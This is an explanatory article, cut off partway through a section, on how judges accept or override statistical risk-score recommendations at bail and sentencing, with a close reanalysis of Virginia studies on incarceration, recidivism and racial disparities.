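# When judges and risk models agree or disagree: sentencing, bail and the value of judicial discretion

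## Risk scores, judges and the four possible combinations

Criminal courts in many high-income countries give judges a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again or miss a court date. The estimate comes from a risk assessment instrument, a formula that turns a few facts about the defendant into a number. The number often comes with a recommendation, such as probation instead of prison or release instead of cash bail, which the judge is free to follow or reject. Most of the research comes from the United States and concerns bail hearings, where a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go home before trial, and sentencing, where a judge decides the punishment after conviction.

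Letting judges depart from the formula could help or harm. A judge may know things about the defendant that the formula leaves out, but may also bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that led courts to adopt a formula. To find out which happens more often, researchers compare the formula's recommendation with the judge's order, and then with what the defendant went on to do.

### From a few facts to a recommendation

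A risk score is calculated from a set of risk factors. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on sentencing in the journal *Judicature*, defines a risk factor as any item that correlates with the outcome and precedes it. It need not cause the outcome. Instruments tend to use only a few factors. Virginia's sentencing instrument for larceny has five: age at the time of the offence, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was already under a legal restraint such as probation. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail instrument, has nine, drawn from age and criminal history.

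Some studies call these tools AI, which can mislead, because their findings are mostly about point systems. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk assessment in courts, concludes that most instruments in use rest on old-fashioned actuarial statistics. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment, for instance, seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that people can add them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working system built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods have not clearly done better in simulations either, and they suggest one reason is that the inputs are few and simple, so there may be little hidden pattern for a flexible model to find.

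Turning a risk score into a recommendation requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff is partly political. Virginia's sentencing commission set its cutoff at the level that would divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison if judges always complied. The Public Safety Assessment produces three separate scores (for missing court, new crime and new violent crime), and a second fixed formula combines them with local considerations such as a county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. A lower cutoff flags more of the people who would reoffend but also more of those who would not, and there is no statistical way to decide how to trade one against the other. So a judge who departs from a recommendation may disagree with the estimate of risk, or may accept the estimate but disagree about how much risk is too much.

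### How accurate the scores are

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of accuracy. If fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a formula that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time but useless. Researchers mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

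The studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail instruments. For sentencing instruments, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 when studies of 500 people or fewer are excluded. If only one person in each pair goes on to have the predicted outcome, an instrument with an AUC of 0.65 ranks the wrong person as riskier in about 35 of 100 pairs. Such a score is informative, but it is a weak basis for sending someone to prison.

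Even these figures may overstate the tools' accuracy. Fazel and colleagues, whose work supplies the sentencing range, found that small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. They found no eligible validation study of Virginia's instrument. Only two of their 36 studies reported calibration, which is whether people with an estimated 30 percent risk do reoffend about 30 percent of the time. Both concerned a tool for sexual offences, and in one the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. This matters for a recommendation because a tool can rank people well and still be wrong about how likely a "high risk" person is to reoffend. Studies also measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither.

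Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions, and accuracy of this kind answers only the first. Predictive validity concerns how well the instrument forecasts the outcome. "AI versus human" concerns whether it forecasts better than an unaided judge, and "AI plus human" concerns what happens to decisions when a judge receives the forecast as advice. An answer to one question does not settle the others, because an instrument may predict fairly well but no better than judges, or predict better than judges but change nothing in court because they ignore it. Studies of agreement and disagreement bear mainly on the last two questions.

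### Why bail and sentencing need separate treatment

A defendant at a bail hearing has not been convicted in the case at hand. The judge is managing a short-term risk, and in some places the law lets the judge consider only whether the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The risk model then estimates roughly what the judge is supposed to decide.

Sentencing has other aims, which *Assessing Risk* sets out in the classic division between retributive and utilitarian views. On the retributive view, punishment should match the offender's blame for a past crime, regardless of what the offender might do in the future. On the utilitarian view, punishment is justified by preventing crime, through deterrence or by restraining the offender. Most uses of risk scores in sentencing follow a compromise proposed by the criminologist Norval Morris, known as limiting retributivism. What the offender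 deserves sets the maximum sentence, and below that maximum the judge may consider the risk of reoffending. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state law, adopted a version of this in 2017 when it endorsed using risk scores to find unusually low-risk offenders and spare them prison.

A risk score covers most of what a bail judge may lawfully consider, but only part of what a sentencing judge must consider. Applying evidence from one setting to the other therefore requires justification.

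### The agreement matrix

In this section, *A* is the recommendation and *D* is the judge's decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation for a bail study. Each variable is 1 for the harsher option and 0 for the more lenient one. At sentencing, the harsher option is usually prison or jail; at bail, it is detention or cash bail. The two variables have four possible combinations, or cells.

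| | Judge lenient (*D* = 0) | Judge harsh (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation lenient (*A* = 0)** | Agreed leniency | Harsh override |
| **Recommendation harsh (*A* = 1)** | Lenient override | Agreed harshness |

An override is any decision that departs from the model's recommendation. It is harsh if it is more severe than the recommendation and lenient if it is less severe.

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge whether the decisions in each cell are correct by what the person would do after a lenient decision. If the person would not reoffend, a lenient decision is correct and a harsh one is a false positive. If the person would reoffend, a harsh decision is correct and a lenient one is a false negative. This standard is crude because, as they acknowledge, the right decision may also depend on what the person would do after a harsh one. For someone who would reoffend whatever the judge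 decided, the standard counts a harsh decision as correct even though it would not prevent the reoffending.

### Three ways to run a court

There are three competing systems. In the first, the judge decides without seeing a risk score. In the second, called substitution, the model's recommendation becomes the decision, which removes the judge's discretion. In the third, which courts use, the judge sees the recommendation and then decides.

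Complementarity means that the judge with the model does better than the judge alone and better than the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, where a loss is a total of errors:

*L*(judge with model) < min { *L*(judge alone), *L*(model alone) }

They also point out that meeting this standard guarantees little. A poor judge and a poor instrument can meet it by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of defendants.

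Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Improving on the unaided human is a less demanding test, but it still matters in court, where the law may forbid letting a formula decide.

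**Does the judge add anything to the model?** Consider any case in one of the two agreement cells. The order and the recommendation are the same, so if one is a mistake then so is the other, and the case counts equally for the judge with the model and for the model alone. Any difference between those two systems has to come from the overrides. With only two options available, every override is either the correction of a wrong recommendation or the spoiling of a right one. Hence:

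correct decisions (judge with model) − correct decisions (model alone) = right overrides − wrong overrides

Overrides therefore settle whether the judge's discretion improves on substitution, and nothing else in the matrix bears on it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple account of why an override might be right or wrong. The instrument uses recorded facts, *X*. The judge has *X* too, plus private information, *U*, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to noise, *ε*, such as the defendant's demeanour, the judge's own fatigue or a vivid detail with no predictive value. Overrides based on *U* should tend to be right, while those based on *ε* should be right no more often than chance. Since the instrument is better than chance, overrides based on *ε* will usually do harm.

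In a hypothetical example, a judge hears 100 cases and overrides the risk model's recommendation in 20. Twelve of those overrides are right and eight are wrong.

| | Judge lenient | Judge harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation lenient** | 55 agreed | 5 overrides (2 right, 3 wrong) |
| **Recommendation harsh** | 15 overrides (10 right, 5 wrong) | 25 agreed |

Suppose that 56 of the 80 agreed decisions are correct. The model alone would then be right in 56 + 8 = 64 cases, because its recommendation was correct in the 8 cases where the judge's override was wrong. The judge with the model would be right in 56 + 12 = 68 cases, because 12 overrides were correct. The difference of 4 comes entirely from the overrides, since changing the arbitrary figure of 56 would change both totals by the same amount.

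Counting this way treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few people believe. Suppose a false negative has a weight of 1 and a false positive has a weight of *c*. The 15 lenient overrides spare ten people needless harshness but lead to five new offences, for a net benefit of 10*c* − 5. The 5 harsh overrides prevent two offences but treat three people too harshly, for a net benefit of 2 − 3*c*. The total is 7*c* − 3. This equals 4 when *c* is 1, as before, so someone who weighs the two errors equally should want to keep this judge's discretion. The total turns negative when *c* falls below about 0.43, so someone who thinks a needless prison term is only a third as bad as a missed reoffender should want that discretion removed.

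**Does the model add anything to the judge?** Here the matrix is no help. The relevant cases are those where the recommendation changed the judge's mind, and they look just like cases where the judge would have agreed anyway. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases the judge would have ruled differently without the score. The same matrix is then compatible with opposite verdicts:

| | Score mostly corrects the judge | Score mostly misleads the judge |
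|---|---|---|
| Changes of mind for the better | 8 | 2 |
| Changes of mind for the worse | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, judge alone | 62 | 74 |
| Correct decisions, model alone | 64 | 64 |
| Correct decisions, judge with model | 68 | 68 |

The left-hand column is a case of complementarity. In the right-hand column, the judge still improves on the model, but the court would do better not to use the score.

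Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general result that a human and a model together are more accurate than either alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones and good changes of mind outnumber bad ones. They sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the human's first view, the model's output and the final decision were each right or wrong, and count the patterns in seven medical studies where clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In one study, radiologists reading knee scans made 203 right overrides and 249 wrong ones, and 47 good changes of mind and 32 bad ones. They ended up slightly more accurate than they were unaided (77 percent against 76) but less accurate than the AI (80 percent).

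Such a count requires a record of the judge's view before seeing the score, but an ordinary court file shows only what the judge did after seeing it. Without a record of that first view, researchers need a comparison group of similar cases that a judge decided without the score. Ideally, the scores are assigned to cases at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial of this kind for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin.

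### What outcomes cannot show

The worked example assumed that we know which decisions were right, which no real study does. Researchers can observe what people do after a judge treats them leniently, but they can never observe whether a defendant jailed until trial would have committed a new crime if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to illustrate this difficulty, in which a decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes are available for evaluating that decision-maker.

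The matrix has outcomes for the left-hand column but not the right. Of the 20 overrides in the example, a researcher could check only the 15 lenient ones, and would find 10 right and 5 wrong. Depending on the 5 harsh ones, right overrides could outnumber wrong ones by anywhere from 0, if all 5 were wrong, to 10, if all 5 were right. At 0, the judge would add nothing to the model. The true margin in the example is 4, but the researcher could not determine that from the data alone.

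Researchers can't observe whether detained defendants would have reoffended, and it is risky to estimate this from released defendants with the same score. Suppose ten defendants have identical scores, and the judge releases six, one of whom reoffends, and detains four. A researcher might assume that the detained defendants would also have reoffended at a rate of one in six. That is about right if the judge's choice was noise. But if the judge had private information, perhaps about a threat against a witness that the score leaves out, three of the four might have gone on to offend, and the assumption would make a careful judge look needlessly severe. The researcher can't assume either explanation, because the study is meant to find out which is correct.

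The gap is slightly different at sentencing, because most prisoners are eventually released and researchers can follow them. But their conduct after release reflects their older age and the effects of prison, so it does not show how they would have behaved on probation two years earlier.

Missing outcomes make it harder to build risk models as well as to grade judges. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that anyone who trains a model on past bail cases has no true label for the defendants whom judges detained. The missing outcomes probably also make it harder for judges to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found tentative signs that people combine their judgment with a model's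 more successfully when they learn how each case turned out. A bail judge can at best learn what happened with the defendants he or she released, and never finds out whether a detained defendant would have been harmless.

A partial solution is to compare overall outcomes rather than judge each decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an approach that assigns a weight to each new crime, missed court date and detention, then compares the totals. A court that detains fewer people with no more crime has done better, whichever individual decisions were mistakes. This approach can compare whole systems, but it can't show whether a judge was right to override a particular risk score.

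Another difficulty is omitted payoffs, which are aims that the judge pursues and the model does not score. Suppose a 19-year-old is convicted of theft and the instrument, which treats youth as a risk factor, recommends jail. The judge agrees that another theft is quite likely but orders probation because, in the judge's view, a teenager is less to blame than an adult. If the teenager steals again, the matrix classifies the decision as a lenient override that went wrong, even though the judge predicted the outcome correctly. Similarly, a judge may send a first-time embezzler who emptied a pension fund to prison as deserved punishment, even if the embezzler poses almost no risk. That decision is recorded as a false positive, although the judge did not base the sentence on a forecast.

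For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against reading a judge's decision as a prediction. At sentencing, counting right and wrong overrides measures how well departures from the model track reoffending. This is a fair test of a judge who claims to see risks that the formula misses, but not of one who was showing mercy. The problem is smaller at bail, where the law may limit judges' aims to preventing flight and new crime. Kleinberg and colleagues took advantage of this in 2018 by using bail decisions to compare judges with a machine-learning model.

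## Virginia: reoffending when judges accept or reject a lenient recommendation

Researchers have measured part of the agreement matrix for sentencing in Virginia, where courts across the state have used a simple point score since 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies. A low score produces a recommendation to spare the person jail or prison, but judges often reject it. In one large study of people with this recommendation, those whom judges locked up reoffended almost twice as often as those whom judges spared. The lead author concluded that following the recommendation reduces crime, which would mean that judges have increased crime by overriding it. But the judges may have locked up people who were already more likely to reoffend, in which case the difference is only weak evidence that their decisions increased crime.

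### How the instrument works

The instrument began as a way to save prison space. In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crimes and required people to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. According to *Assessing Risk*, the legislature feared that the prison system would collapse financially, and set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. It told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to find a statistical method for choosing them.

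*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the commission built the risk instrument. Staff drew a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had either avoided incarceration or recently left jail or prison, and looked for factors that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, a revised version went statewide on 1 July 2002. It gave points for the type of offence, additional offences, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, and prior felony convictions and incarcerations. Virginia dropped the socioeconomic items when it revised the instrument in 2013, so they are not among the five larceny factors listed earlier.

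Defendants get a score only if the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison, they have no past or present violent conviction, and the offence neither carries a mandatory term nor involves selling large amounts of cocaine. If the total is below the cutoff, a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked just beneath the guideline sentence on the cover sheet. In the matrix, a ticked box is *A* = 0 and an empty box is *A* = 1, because the guideline sentence of jail or prison stands when the box is empty.

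The alternative is usually probation, but for people whose guideline sentence is more than 12 months in prison, it can also be a shorter stay in jail. Some defendants who received the recommended leniency may therefore have spent time in jail.

A judge who goes outside the guideline range must give written reasons. When the box recommending an alternative sentence is ticked, the range widens to include the alternative but still includes the ordinary sentence, so a judge can reject the lenient recommendation without explaining why. The choice may not be the judge's alone, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, both sides can see the score while they bargain, and plea agreements often seem to fix a sentence that the judge only has to approve. "Judge" is shorthand here for this whole process, as it is in Stevenson and Doleac.

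Judges often reject lenient recommendations. The commission raised its original cutoff in 2004. By 2016, 46 percent of the people assessed scored as low risk, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Of those, 42 percent received an alternative sentence. So for every 100 people assessed, judges rejected a lenient recommendation in about 27 cases and accepted one in about 19.

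The score ranks people only a little better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579. Stevenson and Doleac also trained a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, on the same facts plus many others from the court worksheets, and its AUC was only 0.591. Both figures are low partly because everyone with a score is a nonviolent offender facing incarceration, which removes the easy comparisons. Two people with ticked boxes may still differ a lot in their risk of reoffending, and a judge might be able to tell them apart.

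### The Tulane study

Yi-Jen Ho, who teaches management science at Tulane University, led a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which Virginia judges had the score. Tulane summarised the results in *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), which calls the point system AI. By Ho's estimates, the recommendation raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent in drug cases, 11 percent in fraud cases and 6 percent in larceny cases. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

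The university's summary does not explain how the study isolated the effect of the recommendation, but a separate comparison is consistent with its finding. Stevenson and Doleac used a regression discontinuity to compare defendants who scored just low enough for a lenient recommendation with those who scored slightly too high. The first group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

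Judges have long sentenced women more leniently than men, and Ho found that the recommendations narrowed that difference. Tulane University reports that judges generally treated Black and white defendants with the same risk score alike, but when the tool recommended probation, they refused it more often if the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Ho suspects unconscious bias and suggests that judges pause before they depart from a recommendation.

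The racial difference looks broader in Stevenson and Doleac's data. Among people sentenced in the first two years after the statewide launch, Black defendants received sentences about 27 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score and similar personal circumstances. Adjusting for the guideline sentence and the judge reduced the difference to about 12 percent. This comparison covers everyone with a score, so it does not fit well with Ho's finding that judges were even-handed until they received a lenient recommendation. After the same adjustment, women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's, so a gap remained even if the recommendations were already making the treatment of men and women more equal.

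Ho's figures for reoffending fill the top row of the matrix.

| | Judge ordered an alternative (*D* = 0) | Judge incarcerated (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Box ticked (*A* = 0)** | about 14% reoffended | 25.71% reoffended |
| **Box empty (*A* = 1)** | not given | not given |

Unfortunately, Tulane University gives no rates for the bottom row, which contains the lenient overrides. These are the only overrides whose outcomes researchers can check directly.

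The university also does not state what counted as reoffending, how long the follow-up lasted or when it began. A rate of 14 percent could be ordinary or very low, depending on what Ho counted. Among nonviolent offenders sentenced in Virginia in fiscal year 2001, Stevenson and Doleac found that 12 to 16 percent had a new felony conviction within three years, but 33 to 40 percent had a new felony charge.

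The starting point matters more, because people in jail have little opportunity to commit crimes that lead to new charges. The designers of Virginia's instrument counted three years from a person's return to the community. Stevenson and Doleac count three years from sentencing to include the effect of incarceration in preventing crime while it lasts. For someone who serves a year, their count includes only two years in the community.

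If the low-scoring people whom judges jailed were no riskier than those they spared, and jail did not affect their later behaviour, both groups would reoffend at 14 percent when counted from release. Counted from sentencing, the jailed group's rate would be nearer 10 percent if each person served a year, because they would spend a third of the period in jail. The actual rate of 25.71 percent is well above both figures, so something other than the starting date separates the two groups. How much of the difference remains to be explained depends on whether the count began at sentencing or release, which the published summary does not state.

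### Splitting the gap into two parts

Ho concluded that "following AI recommendations reduces both incarceration and recidivism". When the tool recommends avoiding incarceration, following it reduces incarceration almost by definition. The claim about recidivism is causal, so testing it means asking what would have happened to the people in the right-hand cell if the judge had agreed with the tool.

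Let *Y* be 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not. Each defendant has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) if the judge incarcerates and *Y*(0) if the judge orders an alternative, and only one of them ever happens. *E* stands for an average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is simply a rate. The gap between Ho's two figures compares *Y*(1) for one group of people with *Y*(0) for a different group. Adding and subtracting the rate at which the jailed people would have reoffended under an alternative splits that gap into two parts:

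*E*[*Y* | *A* = 0, *D* = 1] − *E*[*Y* | *A* = 0, *D* = 0]

= *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *A* = 0, *D* = 1] + (*E*[*Y*(0) | *A* = 0, *D* = 1] − *E*[*Y*(0) | *A* = 0, *D* = 0])

The part before the plus sign is the jail effect, meaning how much incarceration changed reoffending among the people judges incarcerated. The part in round brackets is the risk difference, meaning how much more often those people would have reoffended than the spared group if everyone had received an alternative.

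The left side is 25.71 − 14, or about 11.7 percentage points. The right side has one unknown, the rate *r* at which the jailed people would have reoffended under an alternative. The jail effect is 25.7 − *r* and the risk difference is *r* − 14. These add up to 11.7 for any value of *r*, so we can't tell from Ho's two percentages how much of the gap comes from each.

| If incarceration… | Jail effect | Jailed group's rate under an alternative (*r*) | Risk difference |
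|---|---|---|---|
| raises reoffending enough to explain the whole gap | +11.7 | 14.0% | 0 |
| raises it by less | +5.0 | 20.7% | 6.7 |
| does not change it | 0 | 25.7% | 11.7 |
| lowers it | −7.0 | 32.7% | 18.7 |

Of every 100 low-scoring people whom judges jailed, about 26 reoffended. If incarceration accounts for the whole gap, only 14 would have reoffended under an alternative sentence, so judges who followed the tool would have prevented 12 people from reoffending and saved the cost of jail. This is the case Ho has in mind. If jail raised reoffending by only 5 percentage points, following the tool would still reduce reoffending, but by less than half as much, and the jailed group would have been somewhat riskier from the start.

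If incarceration has no effect on reoffending, 26 of the 100 reoffend whatever the judge does, so following the tool would not reduce reoffending. It would still spare 100 people jail without increasing crime, which is a good argument for following it, but a different argument from the one Ho makes.

In the last row, incarceration lowers reoffending by 7 percentage points. About 33 of the 100 would have reoffended under an alternative, so following the tool would have added 7 reoffenders. Judges would then have prevented some crime, even though the same two percentages seemed to show them causing it.

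In each row, following the recommendation changes reoffending by the same amount as the jail effect, but in the opposite direction. Ho's conclusion holds only if jail increases reoffending, and the gap cannot show whether it does.

### What incarceration does to reoffending in Virginia

To estimate the effect of jail, researchers need people who went to jail or avoided it for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. Two studies have found such people in Virginia.

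*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of incarceration compared with a conviction that leads to no time behind bars. That is close to the comparison in Ho's top row, where everyone has a conviction too. Many Virginia courts assign felony cases to judges more or less at random. In some, a clerk draws coloured stickers from a can, and in others the assignment depends on whether the case number is odd or even. Some judges incarcerate more readily than others, so similar defendants receive different sentences depending on their judge. The researchers compared outcomes for defendants with severe and lenient judges in 183,381 cases, allowing for how often each judge's cases ended in dismissal.

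| Time since sentencing | Effect of incarceration on the chance of a new felony charge (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −9.6 | −15 to −4 |
| Years 2 to 4 | −1.6 | −11 to +8 |
| Years 5 to 7 | +0.3 | −8 to +8 |
| All seven years | −7.1 | −19 to +5 |

Incarceration clearly lowers new charges in the first year, when many defendants are locked up for much of the time. After that, its estimated effect is close to zero. Humphries and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, comparing people on either side of cutoffs in the state's sentencing guidelines. One of their comparisons was between short jail sentences and probation, probably the choice most like a judge's decision about a defendant with a ticked box.

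They also found that a felony conviction without incarceration, compared with a dismissal, raised the chance of a new felony charge by about 10 points in the first year and 24 points over seven years. A criminal record may make it harder to find work and may lead courts to treat the person more severely the next time. They suggest the effect of conviction could explain why studies of jail before trial often find that it increases later crime, while studies of jail after conviction usually do not, because people held before trial are more likely to be convicted. Both of Ho's groups have convictions, so the effect of having a conviction cannot explain the gap between them.

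The second estimate, from the 2019 draft by Stevenson and Doleac, compares people just above and just below the risk score's cutoff for a lenient recommendation. The two groups closely resembled each other, but people just above the cutoff did not get the recommendation, were more likely to go to jail and stayed there longer. They were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven.

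This result bears directly on Ho's claim because only the recommendation changes at the cutoff. Near the cutoff, a lenient recommendation led to more recorded reoffending. The size of the estimate is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Among people who just missed the recommendation, about 6 more in every 100 went to jail or prison, and about 8 fewer in every 100 faced a new charge. Even if jail had stopped all 6 from offending, the rest of the reduction would have to come from longer terms for people who were going to jail anyway. When Stevenson and Doleac counted new felony convictions instead of charges, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found no robust evidence that adopting the tool reduced reoffending across the state.

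Both studies count reoffending from sentencing. If Ho did too, the decomposition should use a jail effect that includes time behind bars. The seven-year estimate of about −7 points is a rough guide to that effect, and it would make the risk difference nearly 19 points. If Ho counted from release, the decomposition should use the effect that remains after people get out. The nearest available estimates, for years 2 to 4 and 5 to 7, are about zero, which would make the risk difference about 12 points. Jail would have to raise reoffending by 11.7 points to explain the whole gap, which is outside every interval in the table. Even an effect of around 8 points, at the top of those intervals, would leave a risk difference of almost 4 points.

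Ho's conclusion could still be right. Humphries and colleagues studied felonies of every kind, including robbery and assault, and the estimate applies to defendants whose sentence depended on which judge they drew. They acknowledge that incarceration may affect smaller groups in ways their data cannot detect. Low-scoring defendants might have more to lose from a jail term, such as a steady job, and come out worse for it. The estimate at the score cutoff is evidence against this for people at the edge of the low-risk group, but it does not cover those with the very lowest scores. Ho's conclusion would still need direct evidence of that kind of harm, which two unadjusted percentages do not provide.

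### Were the judges sorting by risk?

If jail explains little of the gap in reoffending, most of the gap must exist because the people judges jailed despite a lenient recommendation were already more likely to reoffend than the people they spared. If judges had picked at random among low-scoring defendants, the two groups would have been equally risky on average. This suggests that judges tended to jail the riskier members of a group that the tool treated as uniformly low-risk.

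The data from Humphries and colleagues show a similar pattern for felony sentencing in general. After adjusting for offence type, race, gender, prior felony convictions and court, people who went to jail or prison were 2.2 percentage points more likely to face a new felony charge within seven years than those who did not. A separate comparison, based on which judge a defendant happened to get, estimated that incarceration reduced that likelihood by 7.1 points. The two methods weight defendants differently and the second estimate is imprecise, but we would expect this contrast if judges had been incarcerating riskier people.

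Suppose that jail had no effect, so that the judges' sorting alone explained the difference in reoffending. Suppose also that the 2016 split applies to Ho's sample, so that judges jailed 58 of every 100 low-scoring defendants. About 15 of the 58 would then be reoffenders, compared with 6 of the 42 who received an alternative. Treated as a prediction, the judges' choice would have an AUC of about 0.59, which is respectable but far from perfect. The risk score's AUC is almost the same, at 0.579, but that figure covers everyone assessed, while the judges' figure would cover only the low-scoring group.

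Judges can sort defendants by risk without private information. The ticked box shows only that a defendant scored below the cutoff, so it is the same for someone one point below as for someone with the lowest score in the state. The exact score and the facts used to calculate it are in the worksheets, a few pages behind the cover sheet. A judge who simply jailed the higher-scoring members of the low-risk group would be sorting by risk, using only information that was in the score but lost when the cutoff was applied.

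This probably could not produce the whole difference. When Stevenson and Doleac divided defendants sentenced without incarceration into ten groups by score, reoffending was about 14 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one. The spread should be smaller within the low-risk group alone, so a risk difference of 12 to 19 points between jailed and spared defendants seems too large for the score to explain. Adding other recorded facts would not help much either, since they improved the random forest's predictions so little. But Stevenson and Doleac counted new felony convictions within three years. If Ho used a broader measure or a longer follow-up, all the differences would be larger and the score might explain more of them.

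Jailed defendants can differ in risk from those who are not jailed even if no judge sorts defendants by risk, because courts differ. *Judging Risk* found extremely wide variation in how individual judges and whole circuits used the instrument, and most of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. For example, two courts might each have 100 low-scoring defendants. In the first, 30 percent would reoffend under any sentence, and the judges jail 80 at random because they have few programmes to send people to. In the second, 10 percent would reoffend under any sentence, and the judges jail 20 at random.

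| | Jailed | Of whom reoffend | Spared | Of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Second court | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Both courts | 100 | 26 | 100 | 14 |

The totals in this example match Ho's percentages almost exactly, even though jail has no effect and neither court's judges can tell a risky defendant from a safe one. Researchers would have to compare defendants from the same court to rule out differences between courts as the explanation. Tulane University presents the two rates without mentioning any adjustment for court.

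Race could also distort the comparison. Researchers see reoffending only when police and prosecutors act on it, and Stevenson and Doleac note that criminal records may reflect racially unequal policing as much as actual crime. If judges are quicker to jail Black defendants and police are quicker to arrest them, the jailed group will have more recorded reoffending even if its members behave no differently. Ho's figures suggest that this explains little of the 11.7-point gap, because a 6 percent racial difference in who gets probation would only slightly change the make-up of the two groups.

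So private information is a plausible but unproven explanation for part of the risk difference, and someone other than the judge may have held it. For example, a prosecutor who knows that the police suspect a defendant of other thefts can insist on jail as part of a plea agreement, and the outcome will appear in the matrix as a harsh override by the judge.

### Riskier does not mean rightly jailed

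Even if the judges had private information and sorted well, most of the people they jailed would not have reoffended after a lenient decision. By the standard set out earlier, a harsh override is right if the person would have reoffended after a lenient decision, so *r* is the share of harsh overrides that are right. If jail has no effect on reoffending, *r* is 25.7 percent. If jail lowers reoffending by 7 points, *r* is about 33 percent. Even if jail lowers it by 19 points, the extreme end of the seven-year interval, *r* is about 45 percent.

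So judges can be good at finding the riskier people in a low-risk group and still make more errors than the tool would have made alone. Few people in the group reoffend, and a risk moderately above 14 percent is still well below 50 percent. Someone who considers a needless incarceration as bad as a missed reoffender should prefer the tool's recommendation in these cases. To prefer the judges' overrides, they would have to consider a needless incarceration at most about a third as bad if *r* is 25.7 percent, or about half as bad if *r* is 33 percent.

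This standard also favors the judges because it ignores whether jail prevented any reoffending. If jail has no effect on reoffending, the 26 correct overrides in every 100 prevented none. If jail lowers reoffending by 7 percentage points, judges locked up about 14 people for each one whom jail kept from reoffending during the follow-up. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious the prevented crimes were and how long the 14 people spent in jail, which the reoffending rates don't measure.

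Judges may have jailed some of these defendants because they thought the defendants deserved it, and reoffending rates cannot show whether those decisions were right. Virginia lets judges reject a lenient recommendation without giving a reason, so the sentencing form may not show whether a judge jailed a defendant as dangerous or as deserving of punishment.

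## Virginia: why judges departed from the model and what the state gained

Virginia wanted its risk score to free prison space by keeping low-risk offenders out. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the score changed which drug, larceny and fraud offenders went to jail or prison in the first years after its statewide launch in 2002, but not how many. They also found no detectable fall in reoffending. Judges overrode the recommendations often and in consistent ways, especially to spare young people with high scores. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on the judges' aims, which sentencing records show only indirectly. Some of the estimates changed between the evaluation's 2019 draft and the revised article published in 2024.

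### What happened at the cutoff

To test whether judges used the score, Stevenson and Doleac used the regression discontinuity described earlier. They fitted one trend relating score to sentence for people below the cutoff and another for people above it, then attributed the jump between the two trends at the cutoff to the ticked box. Comparing all low scorers with all high scorers would not have answered the question, because high scorers tend to have longer criminal records and would get longer sentences anyway.

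That reasoning fails if the prosecutors and probation officers who fill in the worksheets adjust the points to produce or avoid a tick. People just below the cutoff would then probably differ from people just above it in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac found no jump at the cutoff in age, gender, race, offence, recent convictions or guideline sentence.

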